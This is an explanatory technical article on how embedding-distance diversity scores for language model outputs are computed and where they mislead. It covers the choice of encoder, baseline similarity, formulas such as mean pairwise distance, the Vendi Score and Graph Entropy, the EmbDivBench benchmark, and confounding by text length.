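# What embedding-distance diversity scores measure in language model outputs

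## How an embedding-distance score is computed and what it is used for

An embedding-distance score is a number meant to express how varied a group of texts is. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, treats each list as a direction in space, and measures how far apart the directions are. Researchers use these scores mostly to judge whether a language model gives varied answers or keeps rewording the same one. The scores take little computing power, require no human reader, and work on any text the program can process.

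The input is a response set, meaning several outputs produced for the same prompt. Here is a small invented example for the prompt "Should the city act on rush-hour traffic, and how?"

- A: "Yes. Charge drivers a toll at rush hour."
- B: "It should: make motorists pay to enter during peak times."
- C: "Yes. Run more buses so people leave the car at home."
- D: "No. Never charge drivers a toll at rush hour."

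Some studies instead pool answers to many different prompts, with one answer per prompt. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) did this with 10,000 inputs per task in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*. Their result measures how widely a model's answers range across subjects rather than how many ways it answers one question.

### From text to vector

An encoder is a program that turns a text into a vector, called the text's embedding. Much of the diversity work goes back to one encoder design, *Sentence-BERT*, which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) built by retraining the older language model BERT on about a million sentence pairs. Each pair had one of three labels: the sentences contradict each other, one follows from the other, or neither. Two copies of the network, with identical weights, each read one sentence and produced a vector. A small classifier then predicted the label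 from the two vectors and the difference between them, and training adjusted the network to reduce the classifier's errors.

Researchers wanted one vector per sentence because it makes comparisons faster. BERT by itself compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With one vector per sentence, the same search took about five seconds. Diversity scores benefit in the same way, since comparing all 1,225 pairs among fifty responses requires only fifty runs of the encoder.

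The vectors also worked as intended, at least for single sentences. On seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the angle between Sentence-BERT vectors tracked the ratings with an average rank correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.55 for averaging BERT's raw output.

Newer encoders mostly learn by contrast, a method that González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, describe clearly. Each training text $a_i$ comes with a partner $p_i$ that counts as similar to it. Training lowers the loss

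$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(a_i, p_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(a_i, p_j)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the partners in the current batch and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss gets small only when a text lies close to its own partner and far from everybody else's.

An encoder learns which texts to treat as similar from the pairs it is trained on. Typical pairs are a forum question and its answer, a web page's title and its body, or a scientific paper's title and its abstract. The training data for all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used encoder of the Sentence-BERT family, contained more than a billion pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, used a language model to write about 150 million training pairs. A question and its answer are paired because they share a subject. Training on such pairs makes sense for a search engine, but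 sharing a subject is not obviously what people mean when they ask whether two answers express the same idea.

### From vectors to a score

The usual comparison between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The commonest diversity score, mean pairwise distance, averages this over every pair in a set of $n$ responses and subtracts the result from one:

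$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i, z_j).$$

In the traffic example, if an encoder gives a similarity of 0.9 for answers A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C, the mean similarity is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. The mean pairwise distance is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Papers report diversity on different scales, so the same three answers can get different scores, and anyone comparing numbers across papers should check the scale first. Many studies report the mean similarity itself, which is 0.6 here, so a higher number means less variety. Guo and colleagues halve the distance to keep it between 0 and 1, which gives 0.2. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) presents a general method for turning any two-sentence similarity measure into a diversity score by negating the mean, which gives −0.6.

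The average also does not show how distances vary between pairs. Three answers with a similarity of 0.6 between every pair score 0.4 too, even though none are near-duplicates. Other formulas summarise the same vectors differently. The Vendi Score, for example, gives the effective number of different items in the set.

### What word-overlap scores miss

Before encoders became common, researchers measured variety by counting repeated words, and many still report such counts alongside embedding distances. Distinct-n, from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), is the number of different words (distinct-1) or different two-word sequences (distinct-2) in the outputs, divided by the total number of words. A higher value means less repetition.

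*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced self-BLEU. This metric uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to score each text's overlap with the remaining texts, then averages the scores. Unlike with an embedding-distance score, a higher self-BLEU means less diversity.

Answers A and B above are paraphrases, but all eighteen of their words are different, so distinct-1 is 1.0, the maximum, and self-BLEU detects no overlap. Answers A and D recommend opposite things but share seven words, so their distinct-1 is only 10/17, or 0.59. Counting words therefore makes the paraphrases look more diverse than the opposing recommendations. This is the best reason for using an encoder, which can place "charge drivers a toll" near "make motorists pay" even though the two phrases share no words.

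### What "varied" can mean

A diversity score might measure different kinds of variety, as the same four answers show. Tevet and Berant separate content diversity, which is variety in what the responses say, from form diversity, which is variety in how they say it, such as in words, syntax and layout. A and B differ in form but hardly at all in content, while A and D have conflicting content in almost the same form.

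Stance and approach are two important parts of content. Stance is the position a text takes for or against a claim. For example, A supports the toll and D opposes it. Approach is the underlying strategy of a solution, apart from its wording and notation. A and C both call for the city to act, but A uses a toll to reduce driving and C offers a substitute for it. Two mathematical proofs that use the same trick share an approach even if their symbols differ. Content can also vary while stance and approach stay the same, as it would if two answers proposed the same toll but set it at two dollars and at ten.

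The kind of difference a score measures depends partly on the encoder. In the paper on *emb-diversity*, a software tool with 22 embedding-based measures, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With an encoder trained for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine essays. With an encoder trained for writing style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the machine essays. Whether the machine essays are less diverse therefore depends on which kind of diversity is meant.

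That makes it important to distinguish a score's reliability from its validity. A score is reliable if it gives the same ranking with fresh samples or another encoder, and valid if it changes with the property it is named after. Counting the letters in each answer, for example, is reliable but is not a valid measure of the answer's ideas.

Tevet and Berant devised a direct test of whether a diversity score is valid. Someone produces sets of responses while deliberately raising or lowering one kind of variety, and the tester checks whether the score rises or falls with it. In their content test, crowd workers wrote sets with either high or low variety of content and were told to vary the wording in both cases. A score that responds only to wording should not distinguish the two kinds of set.

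Researchers often report reliability in place of validity because it is easier to show. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) are more careful than most. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compares answers from 23 models with human answers to the same prompts in 13 languages. Repeated answers from one model had a mean similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Two other encoders ranked the models and languages in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. Davey and colleagues note that encoders might agree because of some property they all share, so they also measured the overlap of four-character sequences, which requires no encoder. The gap between models and people held in every language on this measure too. This makes it hard to dismiss the gap as a quirk of encoders, but shared character sequences are a matter of form, so the check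 doesn't show how much of the gap concerns ideas.

### What researchers use the scores for

The best-known use of these scores is to support the claim that language models all sound alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as asking for a metaphor about time. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues connect these figures to the worry that people will think more alike as they repeatedly read the same machine answers.

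Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the single-model measurement with 15 newer models and got almost the same number, 0.805, but they dispute its meaning. They used an LLM judge (a language model that rates, compares or groups responses) to sort answers to 15 of the prompts by core idea, based only on the text. Pairs that answered the same prompt with *different* ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70. A score of 0.8 looks much less dramatic compared with 0.70 than with the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of randomly paired answers to unrelated prompts, which makes it look like near-identity. Some of the effect remains, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

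Embedding-distance scores are also used to find out which stage of training makes a model's answers more uniform. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Mean pairwise distance fell from 0.32 in the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished chat model. Training the model to imitate example answers removed 62% of the original distance in the reasoning line and 38% in the chat line, where a later stage of training on preferred and rejected answers removed another 23%.

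Their word-overlap score, meanwhile, held steady or rose. On story prompts, the reasoning model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied vocabulary to say the same thing. This is plausible, but it assumes that the encoder responds to content and little else. A base model would also start with a high embedding distance if it wandered off the subject.

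The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their marks, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same mark. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made the attempts more varied by forcing unusual opening words. Even when the opening word was removed before diversity was scored, the attempts were more diverse than under ordinary sampling. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.7% with the most likely opening word to 85.4% with the twentieth most likely.

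Kim and No use the score to measure diversity, while *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses it as a training reward. A model learns to rewrite training answers and is rewarded for the distance each rewrite adds to its set. Only rewrites that still fit the task count towards the distance. This restriction is wise because the model will drift towards whatever raises the score, and nonsense may raise it. An LLM judge could be told exactly which kind of variety to reward, but *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that running one during training takes too much computation.

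In all three uses, people interpret a change in distance as a change in ideas, but other changes in the text can also move the score. When Olmo 3's score falls from 0.32 to 0.12, its answers may contain fewer ideas. They may also have settled on one layout or one length, or the model may have stopped producing garbled answers. A novelist looking for plots would mind having fewer ideas but might not notice a uniform layout or length, and getting rid of garbled answers would be an improvement.

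## Choosing the encoder and the formula

Anyone computing an embedding-distance score has to choose an encoder and a formula. The encoder comes first because it sets the distances that the formula summarises.

### Baseline similarity

Many encoders give unrelated texts a high cosine similarity rather than one near 0, so a similarity of 0.9 from such an encoder does not necessarily mean that two texts are almost identical. An encoder's baseline similarity is the average cosine similarity it gives to unrelated texts.

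Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the baseline similarity between random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The average was 0.924 with the encoder DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet). Because all the comments came from political forums, texts with nothing in common might score somewhat lower.

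Suppose a set of responses has a mean similarity of 0.95. With mpnet, that is 94% of the way from the baseline to 1, so the responses are close to duplicates. With DeBERTa, it is only 34% of the way, so they are not much more alike than random comments. Raw scores from different encoders therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

The gap comes largely from training. DeBERTa is a general-purpose language model that never learned to compare sentences. Liu and Shu got one vector per comment by averaging the model's output over the whole comment, a method called mean-pooling. The resulting vectors crowd together because they share a large common part. For vectors of length 1, some algebra shows why this matters:

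$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i, z_j) = \frac{\lVert z_1 + \dots + z_n \rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

For a given number of responses, the mean similarity depends only on the length of the vectors' sum. A component that all the vectors share makes the sum longer, whatever the texts are about. With DeBERTa, a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the mean similarity.

Contrastive training pushes unrelated texts apart, which lowers the baseline, though not always by much. BGE's baseline is still above 0.5 after such training.

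### A 99% similarity without a baseline

Without a baseline, a high similarity score can easily mislead. One example is *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), which compared four open models' answers to 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit with summaries of users' replies. For every model, the average cosine similarity was above 99%, while the word overlap (BLEU-1, which counts shared single words) was below 8%. The paper concludes that the models preserve meaning while using almost entirely different words.

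This study uses the same cosine to compare answers with a reference, not to score diversity. Its encoder was RoBERTa-large with mean-pooling. Like DeBERTa, RoBERTa-large wasn't trained to compare sentences, so its baseline is probably very high. Krishnappa and colleagues don't report the baseline, so we can't tell whether 99% is high.

The paper's examples suggest that a response can score high without repeating the summary. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, the summary's list included the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. One model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the summary didn't mention, and scored 99.52%. A piece of relationship advice that did restate parts of its summary scored 99.53%. Another model answered a question about workplace vocabulary with just a list of words such as "deadline" and "feedback".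 The list shared no words with the summary and still scored 97.95%.

Krishnappa and colleagues also used a model to classify whether each answer followed from the summary, and the results are further evidence against the paraphrase reading. Only 3% to 9% of the answers followed from the summary, and 86% to 90% neither followed from it nor contradicted it. If the answers were paraphrases, far more of them should have followed from it.

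Pairing each answer with the summary for a different question would test this. If the mismatched pairs also score around 99%, the high similarity comes from the encoder. The same check works for diversity scores and takes little extra computation, because the vectors already exist. Researchers can pair responses to different prompts, compute their mean similarity and report it next to the diversity score.

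### Comparing sets with the same encoder

Different baselines matter little when every score comes from one encoder and the scores are used only to compare how varied the sets are. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tests this with three encoders (BGE-M3, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and mpnet) on 5,809 sets of ten responses, generated using three small language models, four prompt collections and five sampling methods.

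The encoders ranked the sets in much the same order. For different sampling methods on the same prompt, the mean pairwise distances from any two encoders had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.94. For averages over whole collections of prompts, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.98. BGE-M3 and mpnet agreed most closely.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result when they tested whether the phrasing of a prompt affects the variety of the answers. They compared five alternative phrasings with a standard one across 108 combinations of topic, scale and diversity formula. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, each alternative gave more varied answers in 80% to 92% of the combinations. With Google's embeddinggemma-300m, the range was 82% to 96%.

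These results are good evidence that the score is reliable, but not that it is valid, since the encoders may share the same weaknesses. The choice of encoder makes some difference even among similar ones. In *One Model, Many Modes*, the correlation between the averaged distances and an LLM judge's diversity ratings was 0.67 with BGE-M3 and 0.52 with Qwen3.

### Meaning, style and what texts imply

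An encoder built for a different purpose can change the conclusion. When Su and colleagues compared human and machine essays, the two groups' diversity scores tied under mpnet, which encodes meaning, but differed widely under an encoder for writing style.

The design explains part of the tie. Su and colleagues used 826 essays by people and 826 by language models, matched by essay question. An encoder for meaning separates essays largely by subject, and both groups covered the same subjects. The tie therefore doesn't show that a model would write varied essays if given the same question many times. The shared subjects are less likely to explain the style result, because the developers of the style encoder trained it to respond to style independently of content.

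Encoders for meaning may also capture only part of it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these encoders mostly capture surface meaning, such as shared words, paraphrase and topic, and often miss what a text implies. They point first to the training data. Datasets for sentence similarity mainly reward literal paraphrase. Datasets for logical inference contain many pairs that differ only in wording, such as two descriptions of the same skateboarding stunt. Search datasets reward matching a query to a document on the same topic. Little in this training would lead an encoder to separate two texts that share a topic but differ in irony, attitude or political slant. The standard benchmarks use similar material, so an encoder can score well on them without separating such texts.

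Sun and colleagues then tested 14 encoders on seven datasets about implied meaning, stance and social meaning, including implicit hate speech and political bias. Random guessing was right 44.8% of the time, and a simple method based on which words appear in the text reached 62.2%. Sentence-BERT reached 64.8%, and the best encoder reached 75.2%.

Sun and colleagues describe the gains over the word-based method as marginal. That is fair for Sentence-BERT, which gained less than three points, but the best encoders gained about 13. Most of the strongest were built from large language models. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the problem as uneven performance rather than complete failure. They also accept that surface meaning may be enough for many uses, such as search.

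A diversity score might do worse than these accuracies suggest. Some of the tests were classification tasks, in which a classifier can learn which directions in the vectors carry the relevant information. Cosine similarity is computed without that learning, so a large difference in topic or wording can outweigh a small difference in attitude. The risk is greatest when all the responses share a topic, as they usually do, and opposing opinions are the obvious case to test.

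### Where the average goes wrong

Once the encoder has set the distances, mean pairwise distance is only one way to summarise them. Consider two sets of ten responses:

- **Set P** contains two unrelated ideas, with five responses for each. Responses with the same idea have a similarity of 1, and responses with different ideas have a similarity of 0.
- **Set Q** contains ten different responses that partly overlap. Every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

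Ten responses make 45 pairs. In P, 25 pairs contain different ideas and have a distance of 1, and the other 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is 25/45, or 0.556. In Q, every distance is 0.5, so the mean is 0.5. Mean pairwise distance ranks P higher, although P has only two distinct responses and Q has ten.

Replacing a repeated response with a new one can even lower the score. Suppose a new response with a similarity of 0.5 to both ideas replaces one of the responses in P. The set now has three distinct responses instead of two, but its mean pairwise distance falls from 0.556 to 0.544.

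*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) illustrates the same fault with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The mean distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points are piled on each corner and the middle is empty. It is only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly over the square.

An embedding space has many more directions than a square, so ten completely unrelated responses would still score higher than P, with a mean distance of 1. The fault matters more when responses have to stay on one subject, because most new ideas will overlap with the old ones.

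### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed their formula from ecology. Ecologists often express diversity as an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, and the number falls as one species becomes dominant. The Vendi Score applies this idea to similarities:

1. Put the similarities between all $n$ responses in a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The diagonal contains 1s, because each response is identical to itself.
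2. Divide every entry by $n$.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the table, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. Roughly speaking, each one is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The shares add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, which is high when they are even, and take its exponential:

$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is 1 if the responses are identical and $n$ if they are completely unrelated. For P, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are 0, so the Vendi Score is 2. For Q, one eigenvalue is 0.55, which reflects what the ten responses have in common, and the other nine are 0.05 each. Q's score is 5.35, so the Vendi Score ranks Q higher. The score also rises, from 2 to 2.3, when the new response replaces a repeat in P.

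Another advantage is that the Vendi Score keeps growing as a set gains ideas. In a large set with equal numbers of responses for each of $k$ unrelated ideas, the mean pairwise distance is about $1 - 1/k$. It is 0.5 for two ideas, 0.9 for ten and 0.98 for fifty, so it hardly changes once a set has more than a few ideas. The Vendi Scores for the same sets are 2, 10 and 50. Friedman and Dieng use coloured shapes to show the same flattening in mean pairwise distance.

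The effective number still depends on the encoder's baseline. For ten unrelated texts in which every pair has exactly the baseline similarity that Liu and Shu measured, the Vendi Score would be 9.6 with mpnet, 5.1 with BGE and 1.5 with DeBERTa. Only the mpnet score is close to the true count of ten. The baseline also changes how to interpret set Q. A similarity of 0.5 indicates substantial overlap with mpnet, but with BGE it is no higher than the similarity between random political comments.

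*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of Vendi Scores that differ in their order, $q$, which determines how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. The original score has $q = 1$. Raising $q$ to 2 lowers set Q's effective number from 5.35 to 3.1, so a paper that uses a Vendi Score should state the order.

### Nearest-neighbour distance and Graph Entropy

Nearest-neighbour distance, also known as Chamfer distance, is easier to compute. For each response, find the distance to the most similar other response, then average these distances:

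$$\text{Chamfer} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

$d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of responses $i$ and $j$. In P every response has an exact repeat, so the score is 0. In Q every response's nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, so the score is 0.5.

This formula is good for exposing repeats, but it can penalise them too heavily. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare two sets of 16 points using the sum of the nearest-neighbour distances, which gives the same ranking as the average. One set has 15 points in the same place and one point elsewhere. The other has two points in each of eight places. The set with eight places scores 0, because every point has a duplicate, while the set with two places scores above 0. A model that gave one answer 15 times and another answer once would likewise score higher than a model that gave eight answers twice each.

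Graph Entropy measures how evenly the distances are spread. For each response, take its distances to all the others and divide them by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1. Then compute the entropy of these shares, and add up the entropies of all the responses:

$$f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}, \qquad \text{Graph Entropy} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_{ij}\log f_{ij}$$

In P, each response has five equal distances to the responses with the other idea and four distances of 0. Its entropy is $\log 5$, or 1.61, and the total for the ten responses is 16.1. In Q, each response has nine equal distances, so its entropy is $\log 9$, or 2.20, and the total is 22.0.

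| Formula | Set P | Set Q | Higher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.556 | 0.5 | P |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 5.35 | Q |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.5 | Q |
| Graph Entropy | 16.1 | 22.0 | Q |

Dividing by the total makes Graph Entropy independent of the overall size of the distances. If every pair in Q had a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the responses would be near-duplicates, but Graph Entropy would still be 22.0, the highest value possible for ten responses.

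In the essay comparison, Graph Entropy barely differed between human and machine essays. With the style encoder, mean pairwise distance was 74% lower for the machine essays than for the human ones, and the Vendi Score was 1.57 compared with 3.3. Graph Entropy was less than 1% lower, at 5,320 compared with 5,369.

In another test, Su and colleagues compared 1,000 news texts with a 1,000-text mixture of news and scientific abstracts. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 138, and mean pairwise distance rose from 0.81 to 0.92. Graph Entropy fell slightly, from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5.

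### Is there a formula without such faults?

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity formula. The score should rise if some distances grow and none shrink (monotonicity). Replacing a duplicate with a new item should always raise the score (uniqueness). The score should also vary continuously with the distances (continuity). None of the existing formulas they examined meets all three requirements.

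Mean pairwise distance fails on uniqueness, as the replacement in set P shows. The Vendi Score fails on monotonicity. In one example with three points, moving one point further from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This error is small compared with ranking four piles of points above an even spread, but it means a small drop in the Vendi Score doesn't always indicate less variety.

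Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two formulas that meet all three requirements, but both take too long to compute to be practical. More recently, *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) presents a formula and a proof that it meets the requirements for points in ordinary Euclidean space, which include embeddings. A formula that meets the requirements may still work poorly on real text, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

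### How EmbDivBench tests the formulas

The broadest experiment so far is EmbDivBench, which appeared in October 2026. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 formulas on three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Set P, for example, has low variety, perfect balance and high disparity.

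For each component, they built a series of five datasets with 10,000 items each, in which only that component increased:

- **Variety:** the number of categories rose from 10 to 50.
- **Balance:** the datasets ranged from one category with half of all the items to 50 categories of equal size.
- **Disparity:** the number of categories stayed at 50, but they came from 10 broader groups at the low end and from 50 at the high end.

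A formula's score is the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct ordering, averaged over five random versions of each series. A score of 1 means the formula ordered the datasets correctly every time.

The benchmark has two tiers. In the simulated tier, a program generates points around category centres without using any text, so the right order is known exactly and no encoder can distort it. The other tier uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with the article's topic as each sentence's category and broader subject areas as the groups. The main encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model in the Sentence-BERT family.

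On the simulated data, mean pairwise distance was one of six formulas with a correlation of at least 0.9 on every component, although it fell short of that when the vectors had 256 or 1,024 dimensions instead of 384. On the Wikipedia sentences, its average correlation fell to about half. The flattening described above may partly explain the drop. Going from 10 to 50 unrelated categories raises the mean distance only from about 0.90 to 0.98, so small differences between the chosen topics could hide the increase.

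Other formulas performed better on real sentences. Graph Entropy had the highest average correlation, at 0.88. Cluster Inertia, which measures how far points lie from the centres of their clusters, reached 0.85. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.82 and the Vendi Score 0.77. But no formula reached 0.9 on all three components, and disparity was the hardest to detect. Every formula responded to more than one component, so a change in a score can't show which kind of diversity has changed.

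### How the encoder changes the results

The formulas' ranking changed when Su and colleagues switched to other semantic encoders. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, but reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which is similar in size to Qwen3, it was strong on balance and weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. As expected, the formulas could not detect differences in meaning with the style encoder.

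Su and colleagues base their main conclusions on MiniLM because the two larger encoders are optimised for search rather than for measuring similarity. This is sensible, but many diversity studies use search encoders, and for those studies the conclusion about mean pairwise distance is less certain.

They nevertheless firmly advise against using mean pairwise distance. For variety, they recommend nearest-neighbour distance or MST Dispersion, which links all the items into one network with the smallest possible total distance and reports that total. They recommend Graph Entropy for balance and MST Dispersion for disparity, though they warn that even MST Dispersion is relatively weak at measuring disparity. If no single component matters most, they suggest Graph Entropy first, with the Vendi Score at $q = 1$ as the second choice. They also tell researchers to confirm that their encoder responds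 to the kind of diversity they want to measure.

### What EmbDivBench leaves open

The Wikipedia tier uses topic labels as a stand-in for meaning, but when one of the authors checked 750 sentences, 134 of them (17.9%) were not about their assigned topic. For instance, a sentence about where an inventor studied electronics was labeled "Prisons" because prisons use the metal detector he invented. Su and colleagues argue that such errors affect all five datasets in a series about equally and so shouldn't change their order. Their counts support this, although they checked only 50 sentences at each level.

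The groups are also imperfect. "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are close in meaning, but the benchmark treats them as far apart because they belong to different subject areas on Wikipedia. The texts are all single English sentences of 100 to 300 characters, so the results might differ for paragraphs, essays or other languages.

EmbDivBench's biggest gap for scoring language model outputs is that it doesn't test response sets. Its datasets contain 10,000 sentences on at least ten topics, whereas a response set might contain 10 to 50 answers to one question. The benchmark also puts two sentences that disagree about the same topic in the same category, although a researcher scoring a response set might want to detect that disagreement.

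The benchmark also checks only the order of the datasets, not the size of the differences between them, so Graph Entropy is a risky choice for response sets even though it ranked first. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, found that the distances between Olmo 3's answers shrank during training. If they had all shrunk in the same proportion, Graph Entropy would not have changed.

The Vendi Score is a better second measure for this purpose because it responds both to shrinking distances and to repeated answers. Mean pairwise distance is still worth reporting, since most earlier studies used it. When mean pairwise distance rises and the Vendi Score falls, the responses may have collapsed into a few distant clusters, as in set P. Reading a sample of the responses will show whether they have.

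## Controlling for length

One model can score lower than another for diversity just because it writes longer answers, since many encoders place longer texts closer together. Length often changes along with what researchers want to study, such as a new stage of training or a different prompt, so they need to rule out length as the cause before they interpret a difference in scores.

### A trend that followed comment length

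Liu and Shu re-examine an earlier study by Liu to show how misleading length can be. The study covered two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, from 2019 to 2025. For each month, Liu embedded comments with DeBERTa and computed their mean similarity. Among users in r/AskConservatives who labelled themselves right-wing, similarity had been falling for years. After December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, it rose 0.0081 above that downward trend. Similarity among left-wing users in r/AskALiberal changed far less. This seemed to show that only conservative discussion had become more uniform.

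But the conservative users' comments had also been getting shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then their length levelled off. If DeBERTa gives shorter comments a lower similarity, this pattern alone would make similarity fall and then flatten. The flattened similarity would be higher than the earlier trend predicted, which looks like a sudden rise.

Liu and Shu tested this with a length-only placebo, replacing every comment with a random comment of similar length from any group or month. The placebo data kept each group's comment lengths but lost its topics, politics and dates. Over 50 repetitions, the placebo series for conservative users correlated at 0.97 with the real one. The difference between the two groups' shifts after December 2022 was 0.0089 in the real data and 0.0072 in the placebo data, so length alone reproduced 81% of that difference.

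Short comments may differ from long ones in subject as well as length, so the placebo could have partly reflected differences in subject. To address this, Liu and Shu ran a simulation with a single pool of 8,000 long comments. For each group and month, they drew comments from this pool and cut them to the lengths observed in the real data. Every group had the same mix of authors and topics, yet the simulation still reproduced 78% of the difference with DeBERTa and 96% with BGE. When they compared only real comments of similar length, no statistically significant difference remained with any of their three encoders.

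They found the same error on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where texts had become longer instead of shorter. On two large technical sites, similarity under DeBERTa rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The average answer had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The placebo rose by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, so length accounted for the whole increase.

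### The same comments at different lengths

The clearest demonstration is a truncation test by Liu and Shu, who took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and kept only the first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words of each. The comments' authors and topics were therefore the same at every length.

| Encoder | Similarity at 10 words | Similarity at 150 words | Mean pairwise distance | Change in distance |
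|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.096 to 0.032 | −67% |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.548 to 0.388 | −29% |

The BGE result is more worrying for diversity research. Unlike DeBERTa, BGE was trained to compare texts, yet the apparent diversity measured with it still fell by 29%. That drop is comparable to effects researchers attribute to training, such as the 23% loss that Karouzos and colleagues traced to one stage of Olmo 3's training. However, most comparisons between models would involve a smaller difference in length than the extreme fifteenfold one here.

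With mpnet, similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady rise, so the distance varied by only about 3%. This makes mpnet the safest of the three, at least for Reddit comments. On Stack Exchange, BGE's similarity stayed nearly constant, while mpnet's fell as answers grew to about 40 words. Even the direction of the effect of length depends on the encoder and the texts, so researchers have to measure it on their own data.

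### The mean vector

The formula that links mean similarity to the sum of the vectors also helps to explain why longer texts can lower the score. Let $m$ be the mean vector, which is that sum divided by $n$, and let $\bar{c}$ be the mean similarity. Rearranging the formula gives an identity for the mean vector:

$$\lVert m \rVert^2 = \frac{n + n(n-1)\,\bar{c}}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\bar{c}.$$

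Since mean pairwise distance is $D = 1 - \bar{c}$, it follows that

$$D = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \lVert m \rVert^2\right).$$

For the three traffic answers with a mean similarity of 0.6, the squared length of the mean vector is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.733, and the distance is 1.5 × 0.267 = 0.4, as before. For 20,000 comments, $1/n$ is negligible, so the squared length is almost equal to the mean similarity. Cutting the comments to ten words instead of 150 reduces the length of BGE's mean vector from 0.78 to 0.67.

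Liu and Shu found that the embeddings of longer comments lie closer to the direction that all the embeddings share. Similarity to that direction correlated with the logarithm of comment length at 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. Longer comments therefore lengthen the mean vector and lower the diversity score.

Mean-pooling is one reason longer texts might move that way. It averages the vectors of a text's tokens (words or parts of words), which preserves what the vectors have in common and partly cancels out their differences. The differences tend to cancel more in longer texts.

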